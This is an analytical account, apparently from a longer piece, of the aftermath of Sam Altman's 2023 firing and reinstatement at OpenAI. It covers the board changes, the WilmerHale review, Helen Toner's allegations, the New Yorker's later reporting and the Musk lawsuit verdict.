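The employees got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor joined the board. But Summers joined instead of Hurd, and D'Angelo, one of the four directors whose resignation the employees had demanded, stayed on. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat. Altman also accepted an inquiry that the employees had not requested.

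OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, when Murati returned as chief technology officer. Metz (2023) reports in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that Microsoft would also join the board as a non-voting observer. The seat made another surprise like the one on 17 November less likely, but Microsoft would have no vote if the directors wanted to fire Altman again.

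## The directors' departures, the review and later testimony

Three of the four directors who removed Altman gave up their seats under the agreement for his return. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI agrees in principle to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO* (2023), a blog post written just after the announcement, lists them as McCauley, Toner and Sutskever. Sutskever lost his seat even though he had signed the employee letter. Toner later announced that she had officially resigned.

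D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI gave no reason for keeping him rather than Toner or McCauley. Some reports overlooked this. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* includes the sentence "The board that fired Altman is gone", then lists D'Angelo among the new directors. Fortune (2023) more accurately called him "a holdover". He could tell the newcomers what the old board had known, but Taylor and Summers could outvote him.

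### The WilmerHale review

Altman had accepted an inquiry as part of the settlement. On 8 December 2023 a Special Committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his firing and his and Brockman's removal from the board. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024 and published the committee's summary of the findings.

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, OpenAI executives and advisers to the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. These figures are hard to interpret, because a few busy executives can produce thousands of messages in a year and "dozens" could mean 30 people or 90. The firm also looked beyond the weekend itself, evaluating management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board and others that it identified during the review, but the summary doesn't name them.

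According to the summary, a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to his firing. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of worry about OpenAI's finances, the safety or security of its products, how fast it was developing them, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners. The directors believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

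WilmerHale also concluded that the board's 17 November post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The finding supports the directors' account of why they acted but does not establish that Altman misled them.

The firm was more critical of how the directors had removed Altman, finding that they had acted on a shortened timetable without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This fits poorly with the "deliberative review process" described in their post. WilmerHale endorsed the post's account of the decision and the reasons for it, but not necessarily its description of the process.

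WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that they were entitled to fire him but not obliged to. That description fits a wide range of conduct over which reasonable boards might disagree about dismissing a chief executive, and the summary does not show where in that range Altman's conduct fell.

WilmerHale may have thought that Altman had misled the directors, but over matters too small to require his dismissal. If the firm had found the accusations baseless, the committee would have had good reason to publish that, although lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible about disputed facts.

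Some headlines went further than the findings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) opens with a narrower claim than its headline, that Altman was cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". According to The Verge's headline, the investigation "says it was wrong to fire Sam Altman". WilmerHale criticised the process and said that dismissal was not required, but it also found that the board was within its rights. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported both parts of the conclusion.

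No dated headline listing has been found for TechCrunch's reports on the directors' departures or the review's March 2024 outcome, so its coverage of both is unconfirmed.

### The new board

The Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed its "full confidence" in both. Taylor said the conclusion was unanimous. D'Angelo was then one of three directors, so he had apparently come to support Altman after voting to fire him. He may still have believed that the firing was justified in November, since his support in March could also reflect what he had seen the firing do to the company.

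OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors on the same day: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman regained the seat he had given up in the settlement, but Brockman did not regain his. The board now had seven members, so four votes would again be enough to remove Altman if the old majority rule still applied. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo remained.

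OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added board committees. The company did not connect these changes to any particular complaint, but the conflict-of-interest policy and the hotline correspond to two matters that Toner raised publicly two months later, Altman's interest in an investment fund and employees' fear of retaliation.

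### A summary without a report

OpenAI published a few paragraphs written for the Special Committee, which had commissioned the review. The committee did not publish interview notes, a list of the allegations or the evidence for any finding.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman that WilmerHale's inquiry had led to no written report. News accounts of their article differ slightly on this. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #16* that the investigation "failed to even release a report", which could mean that one exists, while Tech Brew wrote that the inquiry did not produce one. If Tech Brew is right, WilmerHale presented its conclusions orally and OpenAI was not withholding a longer document. The committee's own statement is consistent with this. In it, the committee said that the firm had "briefed" it several times and did not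 mention a report.

Altman told the two reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". The two accounts cannot both be right about what happened, though Altman may have believed what he said. Some directors told the reporters that doubts about the review might lead to another investigation.

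Farrow and Marantz also questioned the scope of the review. According to thezvi, they described an inquiry that concentrated on possible criminality and looked for a way to acquit Altman. The available evidence does not justify thezvi's own description of the review as "mostly fake". WilmerHale's criticisms of the old board and its finding about a loss of trust have little to do with criminal law. An inquiry designed only to acquit Altman also had no need to confirm that the directors had given their real reasons.

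The choice of overseers is a better reason for caution. According to the article, as thezvi relays it, Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry. Both had joined the board under a deal that Altman helped negotiate, and both were responsible for a company that might have lost its staff and investors if the review had gone against him. These facts don't prove that they steered the review, but they make the absence of a written report more serious, because outsiders cannot check the review's reasoning.

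### Toner's account

Toner gave her fullest early public explanation in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI. She also said that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" and provided screenshots and other documents that they believed showed Altman lying and manipulating people.

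The last of these was not entirely new, as The Washington Post had reported in December 2023 that complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive behaviour were a major factor in his firing. As a director, Toner could confirm that the board had received such complaints, but not that everything in them was true, since she had not witnessed most of the conduct herself.

The new board's position, stated in the March summary, was that the firing had not arisen from concerns about safety or the company's finances. Toner's account does not necessarily contradict this. She complained that Altman had described safety processes inaccurately, and a director can object to that without thinking that any product is dangerous. Similarly, the complaint that he hid his ownership of a fund concerns disclosure more than OpenAI's finances. Both complaints could have been part of the "loss of trust" that WilmerHale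 found.

Toner's account gives readers more to judge than the summary does, because she made specific allegations that other people could confirm or deny. The summary doesn't address them, so readers can't tell whether WilmerHale rejected her claims, accepted them as true but minor, or left some of them unexamined. Toner had reasons to defend a decision that led to her losing her board seat and drew much public criticism, and OpenAI had reasons to want the matter closed.

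### The seventy pages

The New Yorker's reporters also described a dossier that circulated among the directors before the firing. Sutskever and others had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages, documents and photographs at the board's request. They accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Sutskever sent the material as disappearing messages because, thezvi writes, he was afraid of Altman.

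Sutskever's 2026 testimony about his memo to the board supports the report that the dossier existed. OpenAI's summary does not mention the dossier.

Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the article, that there was "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of small episodes. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and was evasive about safety requirements. The first allegation closely resembles the story of one project given to two people, which had failed to convince staff in November 2023. That story now looks more like one of many such episodes than a weak excuse invented for the staff.

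A long list can still mislead, because anyone who searches years of a chief executive's messages for contradictions will find some. Honest managers also change their minds or forget what they promised. The strength of the case depends on how frequent and serious the episodes were compared with ordinary management, which is difficult to judge from a selection.

Some of the episodes went beyond office politics. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. The directors also learned of an old agreement under which Altman would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three men confirmed it, although Altman disputed how the reporters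 characterised it and Brockman called it informal. The board was supposed to decide who ran OpenAI, so the directors had good reason to be alarmed that Altman had privately given two colleagues a similar power.

The article also describes a tense call after the firing. According to people on the call, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality". Altman told the reporters he did not recall saying it. The remark could be an admission or the exasperated reply of someone who had just lost his job and thought the accusation absurd.

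People outside the 2023 board raised similar concerns. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions documents by Dario Amodei as well as Sutskever's. Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He was not part of the later dispute, but he now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people, and Farrow said most of them had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. Farrow leaned towards a milder view than some of his sources did, that Altman is a people-pleaser who tells different groups what they want to hear. He added that Altman had acknowledged problems of this kind and said he had changed.

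### What the trial settled

The testimony of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley in Musk's lawsuit carries more weight than anonymous briefings, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But the three were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and each had a public position to defend by the time they testified.

The jury did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023, so its verdict does not show whom to believe. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that they answered only questions about the time limit and never reached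 Musk's allegations, in which Altman's candour with the board was not the central issue anyway.

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, among other remedies, but the dismissal in May 2026 left Altman in place. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk as saying that he "will be filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit", the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but its article reports only that he announced an appeal.

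### The early explanations after the later evidence

The directors' explanation, that Altman had not been candid with them, is the best supported. WilmerHale accepted it as their real reason, Toner gave examples, and Sutskever had put the accusation in a memo. These sources are not fully independent, since Toner and Sutskever sat on the same board and WilmerHale interviewed members of it. Farrow and Marantz may also have spoken to some of the same people. Even so, it is now hard to argue that "not consistently candid" was a pretext. It is still an open question whether the accusation was fair and whether it justified firing Altman without a hearing.

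Lightcap's "breakdown in communication" also has some support. WilmerHale used a similar phrase, "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", and neither phrase identifies who was to blame. But Lightcap's account now looks incomplete, because directors who had asked for seventy pages of evidence about alleged deception were worried about more than poor communication, and he did not tell staff that.

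The theory that the directors fired Altman over safety or the speed of commercialisation is weaker, at least in its simplest form. Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale all rejected it. WilmerHale's finding carries the most weight because the firm could compare documents and interviews. Nobody has produced evidence that the board wanted to stop a particular product and removed Altman because he refused.

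Inaccurate information about safety could still have contributed to the directors' loss of trust in Altman, even if they did not disagree with him about any release. Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", and both Toner's account and the India episode concern what the board knew about safety. For directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, inaccurate information about safety was more serious than a misleading remark about a live stream. The summary of WilmerHale's finding is too brief to rule out this explanation.

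Later evidence gives almost no support to the story that a letter about Q* prompted the firing. WilmerHale ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes, and Toner did not mention a research breakthrough among the reasons she gave. It is still unclear whether the directors ever received such a letter.
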